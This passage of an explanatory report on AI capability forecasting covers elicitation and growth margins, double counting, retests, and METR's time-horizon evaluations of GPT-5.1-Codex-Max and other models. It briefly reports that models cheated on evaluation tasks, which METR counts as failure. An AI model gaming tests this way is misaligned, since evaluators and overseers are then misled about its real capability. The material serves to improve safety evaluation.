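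The same check applies to the uncertainties. In the correct calculation, removing later techniques reduces the squared log standard deviation by 0.09 (0.30²). If two overlapping margins are treated as independent, the reduction is 0.18.

A growth margin taken from a trend has no separate term for better scaffolds and fine-tuning methods that a reviewer could set to zero, so the reviewer has to ask the forecasters what their margin would be if nobody published a better scaffold or fine-tuning method before 30 April. If they still answer 3.2, they should show that the evaluators behind the trend kept the scaffolds and fine-tuning methods fixed. If they don't know, the overlap can't be ruled out until someone retests an old model.

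The answer can also be misleading when scaffolding and models interact. In the earlier two-by-two example, the listed factors were 1.6 for the new scaffolding and 2.5 for the new model, which gave 20 hours. Without the new scaffolding, the new model reaches only 10 hours, so forecasters who re-estimate everything will report a fall by a factor of 2.0 instead of 1.6. The difference arises because the model's gain depends on the scaffolding, not because anything was counted twice. To check the arithmetic alone, the reviewer keeps the model factor at 2.5, which gives a total of 12.5 hours and a fall by a factor of 1.6.

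### Renewing the margins after a retest

Suppose the evaluators test model A again on 31 January. This time they use two improvements:

- A scaffold that already existed in October lengthens the horizon by a factor of 1.2.
- A scaffold published in December lengthens it by another 1.2.

The new score is 5 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 7.2 hours. The developer now wants a decision that lasts until 31 July.

| | October entry | January entry |
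|---|---|---|
| Score of model A | 5 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Unused techniques | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Later techniques | 1.6, to 30 April | 1.6, to 31 July |
| Successor gains, B compared with A | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Best guess | 24 hours | 28.8 hours |

The first entry covered the October scaffold under unused techniques. Its gain is now in the score, so the evaluators divide the unused-techniques factor of 1.5 by 1.2, which leaves 1.25 for the fine-tuning they still haven't tried. The December scaffold fell under later techniques. Its gain is also in the score, but the later-techniques factor returns to 1.6 because another six months of new techniques lie ahead. The successor factor stays at 2.0 because the decision still concerns the same two models. If any other useful technique had appeared since October and the team hadn't applied it, it would now count as an unused technique.

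If the evaluators multiply the new score by the old margin of 4.8, they get 34.6 hours, which is above the threshold of 30. This counts the October scaffold twice, once in the score and once in the margin.

An equally tempting mistake in the other direction is to divide the whole margin by 1.44, because the score rose by that factor, and multiply the result by 7.2. This gives 24 hours again, as it would whatever the retest had shown. The calculation also leaves out the techniques that will appear between the end of April and the end of July.

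If the decision still ended on 30 April, the margin would have to cover only three months of later techniques. The factor for those techniques would be about 1.26 (the square root of 1.6), and the total would be 22.8 hours. A shorter interval between tests justifies a smaller margin. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers adding a buffer for better techniques, limiting how long results stay valid, or doing both. A developer that does both should make the buffer cover only the time the results stay valid.

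Frequent retests can make evaluations less thorough. When Anthropic changed its testing interval from three months to six, it explained that the shorter interval had pushed teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. In the example, the change would raise the allowance for later techniques from 1.26 to 1.6. That may be worthwhile if the extra time lets evaluators test techniques that they would otherwise have only allowed for in the margin.

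Some assessments stop applying when a new model appears, rather than on a set date. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic extended its conclusions to future models within a specified scope. Such an assessment already allows for some gains in successor models, so a team that reuses it should check how much growth the scope permits before adding a margin for the next model.

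### Comparing the forecast with what happened

When the period ends, evaluators can run both models with both sets of techniques. Running the old model with new scaffolding shows how much better elicitation became. Running the new model with old scaffolding shows how much the model itself improved under the original test conditions. Invented results for the October forecast might look like this:

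| | October test setup | Best April techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 hours | 10.5 hours |
| Model B | 9 hours | 25.2 hours |

The 24-hour forecast was only 5% too low, but its parts were less accurate. Better elicitation improved model A by a factor of 2.1, against a forecast of 2.4 (1.5 × 1.6). With the April techniques, B was 2.4 times as capable as A, against a forecast of 2.0. The two errors nearly cancelled, so a team that compared only the totals would miss them and carry both into its next forecast.

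With the old setup, B was only 1.8 times as capable as A, so the next forecast should start from the 2.4 measured with the April techniques.

A similar comparison could help settle a dispute about recent progress. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in real-world capability came from Claude Code and Codex, not from better models. If so, an older model should perform much better in a later version of those programs. METR has tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, and saw no major improvement over its own scaffolds. That counts against the claim for METR's tasks, though less so for everyday work where a person regularly checks on the agent.

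Forecast errors can also reveal a double count, but only slowly. If a team always counts later techniques twice, its forecasts will be about 1.6 times too high on average. A single forecast could easily miss by that much by chance, given the combined log standard deviation of 0.44. The average error would reach two standard errors after about four independent forecasts, which would take two years if each covered six months, and longer if the measurements were noisy. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that track records for such forecasts did not exist, and warned that there may be few generations of models before dangerous ones arrive. The set-to-zero test is more practical because it works before the first forecast is due.

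### METR's proposal that evaluators declare their margin sufficient

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. METR considers a margin sufficient if the projected capabilities, with more elicitation, scale or time, will not significantly underestimate the true ones.

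Ideally, another team tests the allowance for elicitation by trying to get much better performance from the model, and evaluators later test the whole projection by comparing it with the performance of actual agents. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method when it published the guidelines.

The declaration would discourage margins that are too small, but it would give evaluators no reason to avoid a double count. In the example, a projection of 38.4 hours is more likely to be sufficient than one of 24, so the team that made the arithmetic error takes less risk by signing. A further statement would fix this: "Each listed source enters the total once, and we have checked this by setting each one to zero." The later comparison should record whether each projection was too low and, if it was too high, by how much.

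### A published evaluation examined closely

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is one of the most useful public examples because METR reports how several separate choices affected the time horizon. The ratios in the last column are calculated from METR's figures.

| Treatment of the test | 50% time horizon | Ratio to main result |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2 h 42 min | 1.00 |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min | 1.28 |
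| Cheating counted as success | 3 h 50 min | 1.42 |
| Both changes | about 5 h 15 min | 1.94 |

METR also gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. OpenAI told METR that it had shared any techniques or tools known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this. A reader can learn a good deal about unused techniques from these details and METR's trials of other scaffolds, even without a factor for them.

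These checks are separate from METR's forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR resampled its data many times, estimated the model's current horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models together in each sample, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. This avoids multiplying a pessimistic starting horizon by a separately chosen pessimistic growth rate. METR counts later techniques only once, through the growth rate.

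METR then used 20 hours as its upper bound and explained that most reasonable ways of extrapolating would give less. This is in effect a reserve of about 1.5 for the choice of method.

The forecast doesn't include the corrections in the table. Applying the 1.28 correction for faulty tasks would raise 13 hours 25 minutes to about 17 hours, which is still below the bound. Multiplying by 1.94 instead would give about 26 hours, above the bound, but that would mean counting cheating as success, and METR considers the cheating genuine and sees no reason to do so. The 1.28 correction partly repeats an uncertainty that the forecast already covers, because METR resampled its tasks and the faulty ones dropped out of some samples. The published figures don't show how large that overlap is. METR could have settled the matter by rerunning the forecast without the seven faulty tasks.

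### How earlier forecasts have turned out

METR's forecast for April 2026 can now be compared with events. METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to its tracker on 10 April. An AI-generated news item credited to Smith, which is a weak source, puts the model's horizon at about 5.7 hours when cheating counts as failure, well below the 13 hours 25 minutes in the forecast.

This is only mild support for the forecast. A 97.5th percentile should hold 39 times out of 40, so one success is weak evidence of whether it was too high. By April, METR had also changed its task suite and corrected a statistical mistake. The forecast also allowed for OpenAI having equally capable models internally about 60 days before release, which outsiders could not test.

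CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares several models with METR's older prediction that horizons would double every seven months. It finds that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all reached the predicted lengths one to three months early. At that growth rate, their horizons were 1.1 to 1.35 times as long as predicted. This kind of comparison can't show whether forecasters underestimated the models or the techniques, so an evaluator can't use it to decide which margin to raise.

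Formal reviews of developers' risk reports could fill that gap. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR released both the original review and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Evaluators who revise a margin should likewise keep the old entry beside the new one.

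Under its current policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to judge whether a Risk Report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is strong. A set-to-zero test would fit under either of these criteria. The policy also requires Anthropic to review past reports, but only for changes in safeguards, decisions to deploy models internally between reports, and progress on its safety roadmap. Adding past capability forecasts to that list would require Anthropic to compare them with later results.

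Anthropic requires external review only when a report both covers models that cross the automated-research threshold and omits important information, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review. The trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026).

### Practical obstacles

Evaluators can't rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn. A developer can prevent this problem by keeping the weights, the old scaffold and the test settings. Outside evaluators can ask for a final retest before a model is withdrawn, or include a model with published weights in every round. That model will stay available, but if it is much weaker than the newest systems, it may benefit less from new scaffolding than they do.

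GPT-5's estimated horizon is 55% higher on METR's current task suite than on its old one. An evaluator who compared scores across the two suites could mistake that rise for a factor of 1.55 from better techniques, nearly as large as the 1.6 in the example. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* treats faster estimated progress as the most important news from the update, which makes it more important to know how much of it came from the change in tasks. Running at least one model on both suites gives a conversion factor, though a single model gives only a rough one. Comparing all the scores on the tasks that the suites share is better.

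METR's current suite can't confirm the example's forecast of a 24-hour horizon. To estimate the longest horizon its earlier suite could measure, METR built an imaginary agent that matched the best agent's result on each task. This agent's horizon was only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, and METR considers even these figures biased upwards. Evaluators can still check the intermediate prediction that model A will reach 12 hours, or use a stricter success rate. METR expected the horizon at 80% success to be about a quarter of the horizon at 50%, so 24 hours at 50% would correspond to roughly 6 hours at 80%, which the current suite might be able to measure.

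The measurements needed to check a forecast may be missing. A full time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR warns that its tracker is not a complete record of the most capable models. After its May 2026 update, the tracker still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Developers that plan to check a forecast should therefore set aside time and compute for the reruns when they make it.

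The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers keep the teams that assess models separate from those that build them, and that some also separate the assessors from the people who make the final decision. This protects evaluators from pressure to approve a release, but it can leave nobody responsible for both margins. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations. Their list includes adequate elicitation twice, once for existing models and once for forecasts of future ones. Including both is reasonable in a list of assumptions, but if two teams each set a margin for one of them, they could easily count the same elicitation technique twice.

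One person should therefore own the combined entry and have the authority to question both teams. Before the test, the teams can agree in writing on a date that separates techniques that existed but weren't used from those developed later. The Forum says some developers record their methods in advance, but cautions that evaluators often discover flaws only during the test. Either team should be able to change the plan, provided it records the change and tells the other team.

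The riskiest changes may look like routine improvements. Suppose the forecasters switch from a trend measured with fixed scaffolding to a newer one whose evaluators kept their scaffolds up to date. Their growth margin rises from 2.0 to 3.2, and they report that progress is faster than they thought. The elicitation team keeps its margin of 2.4, which already includes later techniques. The old total of 24 hours was correct, but the new total of 38.4 hours counts scaffolding improvements twice. A change in the data behind either margin should therefore trigger a new set-to-zero test, even if nobody has tested a new model.
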